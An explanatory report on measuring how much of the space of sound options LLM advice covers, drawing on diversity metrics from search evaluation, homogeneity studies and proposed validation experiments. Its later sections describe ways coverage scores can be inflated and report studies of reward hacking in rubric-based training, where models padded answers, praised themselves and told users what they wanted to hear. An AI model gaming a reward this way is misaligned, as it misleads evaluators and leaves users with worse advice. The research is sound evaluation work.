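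Developers can also train for variety within an answer. The method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* gives separate rewards for covering perspectives that people hold and for making each perspective in the answer unique. The first reward compares the answer with human perspectives, so it still requires a kind of reference list.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and similar answers across models

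Asking a second chatbot for advice helps less if all chatbots suggest the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. In one case, two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

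These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers would be if the models didn't converge. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests, but they caution that this is only a guide to the scale. A recipe and a motto, for example, are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues make a stricter comparison, using different ideas for the same request. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% or 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 in a test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the first comparison suggests.

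Newer models don't seem to have changed much on this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between repeated answers from the same model. The study had no human answers for comparison, because the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the ones they collected.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 requests in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models and compared the models' responses with answers that volunteers had written to the same requests.

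| Pairs of answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Asking a second model adds some variety, but less than asking a second person. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, so Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison for a single model's answers using only the first 500 characters, and the gap hardly changed. The study had only about three human answers per request and didn't include the strongest current models.

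Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. Each of the other eight pairs included at least one of two very small models. These models often produced nonsense in languages other than English, and nonsense counts as variety because it is unlike everything else.

Other 2026 results suggest that variety is hard to add. In *IDEAFix*, some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar ideas, mostly involving digital technology. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, models role-playing different people came close to human variety only by writing less fluently.

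### Measuring coverage of human answers without dividing them into options

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, use human answers as the reference but don't sort them into a list. They draw a neighbourhood around each human answer and check whether any model's answer falls inside it:

1. They divide the human answers at random into two equal samples, a reference sample and a comparison sample.
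2. They convert every answer to an embedding, then measure the distance from each reference answer to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference sample. The median of these distances is the radius of every neighbourhood.
3. *Coverage* is the share of reference answers with at least one model answer inside the radius. The *in-boundary rate* is the share of model answers within the radius of at least one reference answer.
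4. They calculate coverage again with the comparison sample in place of the model's answers, to see how well the same number of people would do.

Their example is a request for uses of a rope. The four human answers are "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Coverage is 3/4 because only the belt has no match among the model's suggestions. The in-boundary rate is 2/3 because the lash isn't near any human answer.

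This differs from coverage of options, which is 2/3 here because the model names two of the three uses in the human answers. Yang and colleagues' measure gives more weight to ideas that more people suggest. If 60 of 100 tenants recommended writing to the landlord and their answers were close together, a model that mentioned only the letter could score about 0.60.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words as unlike each other as possible, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. They used two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The table shows average coverage.

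| Source of answers | Rope uses | Unlike words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Equal number of people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

The higher temperature raised coverage on every task but lowered the in-boundary rate, from 0.971 to 0.917 for the rope. Some of the additional answers were therefore unlike anything a person had suggested. They may be original or useless, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

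The models fell furthest behind on unusual answers. For the rope, the model with the best coverage reached 70% of the human benchmark overall but only 41% among the most unusual 30% of human answers. For the unlike words, the figures were 75% and 24%, and for fan fiction 62% and 41%. If the same were true of advice, models would be most likely to omit the options that few people think of.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the radius. The next table gives the models' coverage as a share of the human benchmark, averaged over both temperatures. Yang and colleagues used the 50th percentile (the median) in their main results.

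| Percentile used for the radius | Rope uses | Unlike words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 50th | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 75th | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 90th | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The models show less variety than people at every radius, so that finding seems fairly secure for these models. The size of the gap depends largely on how variety is defined. The fan fiction comparison is also uneven, because the models wrote complete stories on request, while the human texts were excerpts from work written for a fan community.

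Two answers that count as a match don't always express the same idea. Two people and two language models rated 600 pairs of neighbouring answers. For the rope, they judged the uses clearly similar in 77% of matched pairs and 23% of unmatched pairs. For fan fiction, they judged the events clearly similar in only 32% of matched pairs.

In the study, models that gave more varied answers tended to cover more options, but not reliably enough for variety to replace a reference list. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between variety and coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and the embedding model.

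### Where these measures help

Variety measures are probably most useful for finding candidates for a reference list. Evaluators could collect advice from people and models, split it into single suggestions, and group the suggestions by their embeddings. Experts would then read a few suggestions from each group, and all those that fit no group, to decide which are sound and which describe the same option. Grouping mistakes matter less here because people make the final decision.

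Evaluators could use Yang and colleagues' method to check lists pooled from model answers by looking for human suggestions with no similar model suggestion. For example, if several tenants say they let the landlord keep the money and no model answer includes anything similar, the search would show that the pooled list is missing the option of dropping the matter.

These measures can also detect convergence. Adding models to a pool may add little variety when their answers are very similar. Yang and colleagues mixed equal shares of answers from all ten combinations of model and temperature, keeping the total number of answers the same. The mixture covered less than the best single combination on two of the three tasks (0.561 against 0.622 for the rope task). For advice, evaluators should compare the similarity between models with the similarity between people who answered the same request,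 using the same embedding model and length limit for both. If the variety of a model's answers drops sharply after an update, evaluators can read the answers to see whether an option has disappeared or only the wording has changed.

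## Testing whether a coverage metric measures what it should

Coverage metrics often give conflicting results, as they do for Answers A and B, so evaluators need a way to decide which to trust. Search researchers check metrics against formal rules, measure how reliably the metrics distinguish between search engines, and compare them with people's preferences. Finding out whether people make better decisions when an answer covers more options takes an experiment, because none of these methods tests that.

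### Ten formal rules

Amigó and colleagues listed ten requirements for a metric of diversity in search results. The table paraphrases each requirement and shows which of five metrics fail to meet it. The five metrics are subtopic recall, alpha-nDCG, NDCG-IA, ERR-IA and the D#-measures.

| Requirement | Metrics that break it |
|---|---|
| 1. Moving a more relevant document above a less relevant one raises the score | Subtopic recall |
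| 2. Such a swap matters more near the top | Subtopic recall |
| 3. One relevant document in first place beats a very large number that follow equally many irrelevant ones | NDCG-IA, D# |
| 4. A small number of relevant documents can beat a single one in first place, even if they follow equally many irrelevant ones | Subtopic recall, ERR-IA |
| 5. Adding an irrelevant document at the end lowers the score | All five |
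| 6. Replacing a document with one more relevant to every subtopic raises the score | Subtopic recall |
| 7. A document adds more if earlier ones have covered its subtopic less often | Subtopic recall, NDCG-IA, D# |
| 8. The same holds when documents cover subtopics to different degrees | Subtopic recall, alpha-nDCG, NDCG-IA, D# |
| 9. Once a document has fully dealt with a subtopic, another on it adds nothing | Alpha-nDCG, NDCG-IA, D# |
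| 10. Subtopics with more weight affect the score more | Subtopic recall, alpha-nDCG |

Subtopic recall breaks eight of the ten rules, but this is less serious than it sounds, partly because several of the rules concern order, which matters less in a short answer than in a long list of documents. It breaks rule 7 only because of a tie. The rule requires a second passage on court to add more to the score than a third passage on the written demand, but neither adds anything to subtopic recall.

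Rule 5 matters more for advice than for search. Comparisons of search engines usually look at a fixed number of results, so an engine can't gain or lose by returning a longer list, but a language model controls the length of its answer. If Answer C puts its fourteen unsuitable suggestions last, they don't lower any of the five scores.

Amigó and colleagues built a penalty for irrelevant material into a new metric, *Rank-Biased Utility* (RBU), which meets all ten requirements. When each passage covers one option and all passages have the same quality, the formula is:

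RBU = sum over passages of p^i × (share × quality × (1 − quality)^r − e)

Here i is the passage's position, p is the chance that a reader goes on to the next passage, and e is the effort of reading a passage. As in ERR-IA, r is the number of earlier passages on the same option. The next table uses p = 0.9 and a quality of 0.5, and assumes that Answer C puts its sound options first.

| Answer | e = 0 | e = 0.01 | e = 0.05 |
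|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| One passage on each of the six options | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The penalty works on Answer C, but it can also lower the score of sound advice. A first passage on the housing authority earns 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. If e is 0.05, adding that passage lowers the score, just as adding an unsuitable suggestion would. A new option raises RBU only if its share times its quality exceeds e, so a high e penalizes mentioning options that few people need.

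RBU also does little to limit credit for repetition. It meets rule 9, on *saturation*, only because later passages on an option add nothing after a passage with a quality of 1. At a quality of 0.5, a third passage on the written demand still adds 0.044 before the discount for position, more than the first passage on the housing authority adds. That is why B ties with an answer that names all six options. Subtopic recall avoids this by giving no credit for an option after its first mention.

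Amigó and colleagues tested RBU by measuring how often a metric agreed when every other metric rated one result list at least as high as another. They call this *metric unanimity* and report it on a logarithmic scale, converted to percentages here. On 30 sets of results from TREC's 2014 web track, RBU agreed in 87.2% of such cases, the best other metric in 86.8%, and subtopic recall in at most 66%.

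The gap widened when the lists were cut at random lengths of up to 50 documents. RBU then agreed in 98.7% of cases, while the next best metrics, and RBU with e set to zero, agreed in 85.3%. In a separate TREC task, where systems had to decide when to stop returning documents, RBU again did well only with the effort term. This suggests that a length penalty is useful when answers differ in length, as advice does. However, unanimity only compares metrics with each other, and all of them could fail to measure what people need.

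### How many requests it takes to separate two models

A metric is of little use if its results depend on which requests the evaluator happened to choose. *Discriminative power* measures this kind of reliability as the share of all system pairs for which the metric shows a statistically significant difference.

NTCIR used 100 requests per language for its diversity task, while TREC used 50 a year. Sakai and Song, in *Diversified Search Evaluation*, found that going from 100 to 50 could halve discriminative power and substantially change the ranking of the systems. With 100 requests in Chinese, D#-nDCG separated 140 of 276 pairs of systems, or 51%, and a version of ERR-IA separated 109, or 39%. With 50 requests, the figure for D#-nDCG fell to 27%. This was close to a worst case, because they removed the requests on which the systems differed most. Removing just ten swapped the top two systems.

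In their earlier test on TREC's 2009 data, Sakai and Song concluded that D#-measures had several advantages over both alpha-nDCG and intent-aware metrics. They also found that, with the right metric, diversity experiments could be as reliable as ordinary search experiments with the same number of requests.

For advice, evaluators can estimate the number of requests from a small pilot. They give both models the same requests and calculate the difference in coverage for each one. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level:

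requests needed ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ average difference)²

If the standard deviation is 0.25, detecting an average difference of 0.10 takes about 50 requests, detecting 0.05 takes 200, and detecting 0.02 takes 1,250. OvertonBench has 60 questions, so it isn't surprising that only one of its eight models differed clearly from the average.

Comparing many models takes even more requests. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. Evaluators can use a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons, as Sakai and Song did. Repeating each request several times reduces the noise from varying answers but doesn't make up for having too few different requests. Adding requests doesn't fix the comparison if the judge model makes different errors for different models.

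Reliability is also no guarantee of meaning. A metric that counted the words in each answer would separate most pairs of models very reliably.

### Whether the difference comes from coverage

A coverage metric may score two systems differently for reasons that have little to do with coverage. *Increasing evaluation sensitivity to diversity* (Golbus, Aslam and Clarke, 2013) describes an experiment in which methods for diversifying a good set of results raised the diversity metric alpha-nDCG from about 0.35 to 0.45. Deleting the irrelevant documents instead, with no attempt at variety, raised it to almost 0.6. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore gain more by improving relevance than by adding variety.

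In *Analysis of Various Evaluation Measures for Diversity*, Chandar and Carterette separated the effects of relevance and diversity on each metric. Real systems were little help, because none of the 48 entries in TREC's 2009 diversity task combined high relevance with low diversity, or low relevance with high diversity. So they assembled random rankings with low, medium or high precision and low, medium or high subtopic recall, and calculated how much of the variation in each metric came from each.

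| Source of variation | Alpha-nDCG | ERR-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 52% | 29% |
| Relevance | 16% | 22% |
| Differences between requests | 15% | 13% |
| Everything else | 17% | 36% |

In a test that also varied how early the subtopics appeared, order accounted for 29% of the variation in ERR-IA and diversity for 22%. By this test, alpha-nDCG is a much better measure of diversity than ERR-IA. But the test defines diversity as subtopic recall, so it can't show that subtopic recall is the right thing to measure.

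Evaluators of advice face a similar problem if the models that name more options also write longer or better answers. They can avoid it by editing answers, for example by replacing the passage on mediation in Answer A with a second passage of the same length on the written demand. This edit would lower subtopic recall from 0.50 to 0.33 and alpha-nDCG at a depth of three from 1.00 to 0.88. With a passage quality of 0.5, the chance of satisfying the average sender would fall only from 0.38 to 0.36, although one sender in five would lose their best option. Rewording a passage without changing its advice should not change a coverage score. If it does, the matching is probably at fault.

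### Whether people agree with the score

Two versions of the same study compared metrics directly with people's judgments. *Which Diversity Evaluation Measures Are Good?* (2019) used a majority vote to decide which of two pages of search results was better. *Diversified Search Evaluation Measures That Align with User Perception* (Sakai and Zeng, 2020) reanalysed the data to account for how many people agreed.

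Sakai and Zeng took pages of ten search results from systems in NTCIR's Japanese diversity task. They kept pairs of pages whose precision and subtopic recall both differed by at least 0.1, which left 1,127 pairs for 43 queries. Fifteen students, all native speakers of Japanese, looked at every pair and said which page was more relevant to the query. They were also asked to imagine that many people had typed the query, and to say which page would probably satisfy more of them.

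A metric's *agreement rate* for a pair is the share of the 15 students who preferred the page that the metric scored higher. The table shows averages over all pairs.

| Metric or person | Agreement on diversity | Agreement on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| D#-nDCG | 0.735 | 0.720 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.728 | 0.702 |
| RBU (p = 0.99) | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| NDCG-IA | 0.702 | 0.693 |
| ERR-IA | 0.683 | 0.679 |
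| Best student | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Median student | 0.704 | 0.720 |
| Worst student | 0.599 | 0.638 |

On diversity, D#-nDCG did significantly better than either intent-aware metric, but its small lead over subtopic recall wasn't significant. D#-nDCG also beat the median student. That comparison may understate its performance, because each student's rate includes agreement with their own answer. Without that, the best student's rate on diversity would fall to about 0.74, level with D#-nDCG. Sakai and Zeng's extended journal study also recommends D#-measures for diversified search.

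These results fit the formal requirements poorly. D#-measures meet five of the ten requirements and subtopic recall meets two, yet both agreed with people's judgments more often than RBU, which meets all ten, and ERR-IA, which meets eight. Sakai and Zeng note that some of the requirements rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as that no document serves more than one intent. Advice breaks that assumption when one sentence covers two options, such as asking a tenants' union to arrange mediation.

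The study has limits as a guide to measuring coverage in advice. Every page had ten results, so the effort term in RBU was the same for both pages in a pair, and its penalty for irrelevant material could not affect the comparison. Choosing pairs that differed in subtopic recall probably favoured subtopic recall and the D#-measures, which include it. Alpha-nDCG wasn't among the 21 metrics.

The students' preferences on the relevance and diversity questions were also highly correlated (0.90). They may have found it hard to imagine what other people wanted, or the more relevant pages may also have been more diverse. Agreement between students was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 on diversity).

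An evaluator repeating this with advice could make the task easier by describing particular people who might send the question. The evaluator could describe one tenant who is afraid of the landlord and another whose landlord has moved abroad, then ask which answer serves each better, rather than which would help more tenants. Even then, assessors who compare two answers may not notice an option that is missing from both.

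### Whether more options help people decide

*Choice overload* is the idea that having too many options makes people put off a decision, choose worse or feel less satisfied. If this effect were common, a higher coverage score could mean worse advice.

The evidence on choice overload from consumer research is mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied a lot between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) looked for conditions that could explain the variation and concluded that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to spend as little effort as possible.

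Several of these conditions may apply to a tenant who doesn't know the law and has to compare a court claim with mediation. But a typical experiment compared sets of about six products with sets of two dozen or more. By that standard, the six options for the deposit are a small set and the twenty suggestions in Answer C are a large one.

The right number of options probably depends on how much the person has said. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopper who describes what they want and an AI assistant that recommends several products. Describing preferences and looking through recommendations both take effort. When the shopper leaves some preferences out, the assistant has to offer more products to allow for them. In one worked case, where preferences have 15 dimensions, the best number of products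 is also 15. The model assumes that people always pick the best product on the list, so it accounts for the effort of choosing but not for mistakes.

Experiments on AI advice have begun to vary the options directly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five specialists had rated the possible treatments in advance.

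| Advice from the AI system | Physicians' choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between one recommendation and the options to avoid. So the experiment doesn't show that one recommendation is better than several options, or that any of the advice was better than none.

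It does suggest how offering several options might do harm. Physicians who saw one poor recommendation often moved to a similar but better treatment. Those who saw two or three options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without advice, and they were no more likely to choose one when the advice was good. Some also said conflicting options frustrated them.

The physicians presumably knew the treatments already, so a list could only draw their attention to some of them. A tenant who has never heard of mediation has more to gain from a list. The advice was also poor on these cases, so this tests validity as much as coverage.

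*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how people responded to 307 moral dilemmas with either the original two options or four. The two additions were a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. With four options, people chose one of the additions about 60% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so this isn't strong evidence that the shorter list was inadequate. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so people didn't face the consequences of their choices.

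The same data give a reason not to use models as stand-ins for people. People chose the additions at almost the same rate whether a person or GPT-5 had written them (60% and 62%). Fifteen language models chose them 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written additions belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain some of the models' gap, but people's rates hardly differed between the same two sets of dilemmas.

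In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing and the two options they had in mind, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked to AI-generated versions of themselves, 30 years older, who had lived with each choice. One group also talked to a future self who had taken a third path the system suggested, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. That group was more likely than the control group to adopt a new alternative.

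So people sometimes take up an option they hadn't thought of. But participants who met only one future self also moved towards that self's choice, which suggests that some of the effect was persuasion. The study recorded decisions straight after the conversation, too early to tell whether the new option was a good one.

None of these experiments varied what share of the listed sound options an answer covered while keeping the rest of the advice the same. It is still unknown whether a higher coverage score leads to better decisions.

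### A study that would validate a coverage score

A validation study would need to follow people after they read the advice. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) draws on a long-standing idea in consumer research that people first narrow the available products to a small *consideration set* and then choose from it. Coverage should affect the consideration set most directly, so the validation study should measure both that set and the final choice.

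For the deposit, researchers could recruit tenants who have a dispute but haven't acted yet, and assign them at random to one of three answers:

| Answer | Options | Words per option | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Broad | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Deep | 2 | 300 | 600 |

The broad and deep answers are the same length, so comparing them shows the effect of covering more options. Comparing the deep answer with the short one shows the effect of more explanation. The answers with two options should include the written demand, as nearly any real answer would, and one other sound option chosen at random. Half the answers of each kind should also recommend an option, since a recommendation may help people cope with a longer list.

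The study would then run as follows:

1. Before reading the answer, tenants describe their situation and write down everything they are considering.
2. A day after reading it, they write down again what they are considering. They do this from memory, because a checklist would tell them about the options that their answer left out.
3. Three months later, they report what they did and how much money they got back. Housing advisers who don't know which answer each tenant read then rate how well the choice suited that tenant.
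4. Tenants fill in the Decision Regret Scale, a validated set of five questions that *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used in an experiment on attitudes to AI.
5. Finally, they see all six options and say whether they would have tried any that they hadn't known about.

The last step is necessary because people can't regret missing an option they have never heard of. A tenant who wrote one letter, gave up and felt fine about it would have a low regret score, even if mediation would have recovered the whole deposit. The question has to come after the regret scale because asking it earlier would influence answers on the scale.

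Withholding sound options from people with real disputes could cost them money. Researchers could reduce the risk by giving every participant the phone number of a free advice service and recording who calls it, though this would probably shrink the differences between the groups.

The study would also have to be large. If 40% of tenants make a good choice after one answer and 50% after another, researchers need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require about 1,200 people, five times as many as in the sepsis experiment. Even then, the housing authority would be the best option for only about 20 people in each group, too few to show whether mentioning it helps them. Researchers would also learn little about advice on health or work from a study of deposits alone, so they would need to repeat it with other kinds of request.

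With these data, researchers could calculate subtopic recall, weighted recall and the other scores for every answer, and see which best predicts what tenants considered and how well they chose. If readers of the broad answer consider a larger number of sound options but choose no better, coverage measures what people learn from advice, and evaluators shouldn't present it as a measure of the advice's quality. If they choose worse, the score should cap the number of options it rewards.

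## How a score can rise while the advice gets no better

A coverage score can rise when an answer names more options, whether or not they help. Answer C is an extreme case, with a recall of 1.00 but a validity of only 0.30. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.46, below A's 0.67 and B's 0.80.

The harmonic mean penalizes Answer C, but subtler methods can still inflate a score. The table shows how six changes to Answer A would affect its coverage and what each one exploits.

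| Change to Answer A | What it exploits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Name the three missing options in a line each | A bare mention counts as much as an explanation | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Add "don't bother with a tenants' union, the housing authority or letting it go" | A mention counts even if the answer dismisses the option | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Split small claims court into three routes | The eight-row list has a row for each route | 0.38 to 0.63 |
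| Add ten guesses, nine of them unsound | Recall has no penalty for wrong guesses | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Add ten passages of general advice about deposits | More text gives the judge more chances to make a mistake | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Find out what is on the list and name it all | The list stands in for the option space | 0.50 to 1.00 |

The row on general advice is based on an assumed 5% chance that each added passage makes the judge wrongly credit any particular missing option. With ten added passages, the chance that the judge wrongly credits that option rises to 40%.

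Some of these changes help a little, since a tenant who reads one line about legal aid can at least ask a follow-up question. The dismissive sentence is worse, because it steers the tenant away from three sound options without giving a reason. Validity is still perfect because all six options are on the list, so the harmonic mean rises to 1.00.

### Gaming the correction

The harmonic mean can also be written as:

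harmonic mean = 2 × listed options named ÷ (options on the list + options named)

An extra suggestion raises the score, on average, if its chance of being a listed option that isn't already in the answer is more than half the current score. For Answer A, which scores 0.67, that chance must be more than one in three. An answer with all six listed options and five unsuitable ones scores 12/17, or 0.71, which is still higher than Answer A's score.

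The formula also rewards leaving out good advice that isn't on the list. If Answer A suggests offering to split the disputed sum, an unlisted option, its score falls from 0.67 to 0.60. A developer who notices this can raise the score by deleting the suggestion, but the tenant then loses a reasonable option. An adviser who names all six listed options and three sound unlisted ones scores 12/15, or 0.80. Answer B gets the same score, although it never mentions mediation and describes the same letter three times.

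Evaluators can fix this by checking unlisted suggestions and adding the sound ones to the list. They then have to rescore every earlier answer, because a longer list lowers the coverage of any answer that lacks the new option.

### What training does unprompted

Some score inflation is deliberate, but a model can also learn it without anyone trying to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If long lists score well, the model learns to write them. Developers can get the same result without training by trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores highest.

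The closest evidence comes from training models on *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A reference list of options works like a rubric in which every criterion is "mentions this option".

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical requests. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them.

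The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including content and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Subtopic recall is even more one-sided because it rewards only inclusion.

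The ratings without rubrics also have weaknesses. Models gave these ratings under instructions to mark down long lists containing several errors, which may have made them harsher on the trained model. The researchers also trained only once with each set-up. On requests from HealthBench, a separate medical test, the overall rating fell by just 0.24, so the size of the decline depends on the requests.

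A less accurate judge made the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for the medical requests, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in training and 65% of those it newly credited later. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate of unanimous rejection stayed between 15% and 21%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in much the same way.

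In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench requests it hadn't trained on, and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers against the same criteria. Both scores rose at first. At about step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. If Claude were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would still have risen.

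Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other behaviors that can earn undeserved credit in this kind of training, including self-praise and telling users what they want to hear.

### Training for breadth of viewpoint

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* comes closer to training for coverage itself. Each question in its dataset has a list of at least five perspectives, most of them written by a language model and reviewed by people. The reward has three parts:

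- *Coverage* earns up to 1.5 points for the share of listed perspectives that match one in the answer. Each perspective in the answer can match only one on the list.
- *Uniqueness* earns up to 0.3 points for the share of perspectives in the answer that don't repeat each other.
- *Format* earns up to 0.2 points for following a set layout.

The coverage reward rises in steps and reaches its maximum once a response covers 80% of the list, so a model gets no more reward for covering the rest. If the list consists of options, the ones left out might well be the rare ones.

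The next table compares trained models with models that were only prompted to give several perspectives. The middle column shows how well answers match the lists for test questions from the same dataset. The last column shows results on a modified version of OvertonBench, whose questions come from elsewhere.

| Model | Dataset's own lists | Modified OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
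| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training raised scores on both tests, but much more on the dataset's own lists than on OvertonBench. The smaller model's score rose by 72% on the lists and by 10% on OvertonBench. The trained Qwen3-8B scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the lists but lower on OvertonBench. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the models seem to have learned partly to cover more views and partly to write the kind of perspective that this dataset lists.

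The change to OvertonBench also affects what the last column means. In the original test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, people rated how well an answer represented their own perspective, and the automated version predicts those ratings. The modified judge instead checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches what the person wrote. Suppose an answer on gun control gives six positions a paragraph each. A supporter of stricter laws might feel only partly represented and rate it 3, but the modified judge could give it a 4 for containing one clear paragraph on stricter laws. Since 4 is the cutoff for coverage, this change alone could make the supporter's view count as covered.

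The paper acknowledges that this changes the definition of representation, and calls it an adjusted setting. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the original eight models' scores, which came from human ratings. Those ratings can't validate the new judge either, because the raters were answering a different question. Inclusion suits advice better than felt representation does, but a model can satisfy it more easily, by adding a paragraph for every group.

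### Learning the list

If a developer knows the list, a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on other requests. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured in *Insider Knowledge* how much knowing the list raises the score. Their system, Crucible, drafts its own list of nuggets for a request, finds sentences that cover them and assembles a report. They tested it on 19 requests for which people had written the official nuggets without help from a language model.

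When Crucible used the official nuggets instead of its own, its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When it also had the judge's instructions, its scores for recall, relevance and citations all reached 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers then compared the basic system's report on one request with the report from the version that had this inside knowledge, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. This was only one pair of reports, but near-perfect scores should have made the choice easier.

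Dietz and colleagues stress that this can happen by accident. If evaluators use a language model to draft the list and developers use a similar one to plan the answers, the two models will probably produce the same options. On the deposit request, both might list the written demand and small claims court but leave out dropping the matter. The answer would then get full marks even though nobody leaked the list.

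### Length bias in judge models

A longer answer could also score better because the judge favors long answers, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, choose between pairs of answers. For every model, the correlation between the difference in length and the choice was below 0.011, or practically zero. They limit this finding to the one set of instructions they used.

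In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested model judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some models showed a clear preference. For each judge, the table shows the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
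|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges were also among the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and these differences can hide a preference about length that is clear when the content is the same. The judges did take content into account. When Soumik cut answers short so that they were incomplete, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five strongly preferred formatted text to plain text with the same content, while two people who judged some of the same pairs preferred it only slightly.

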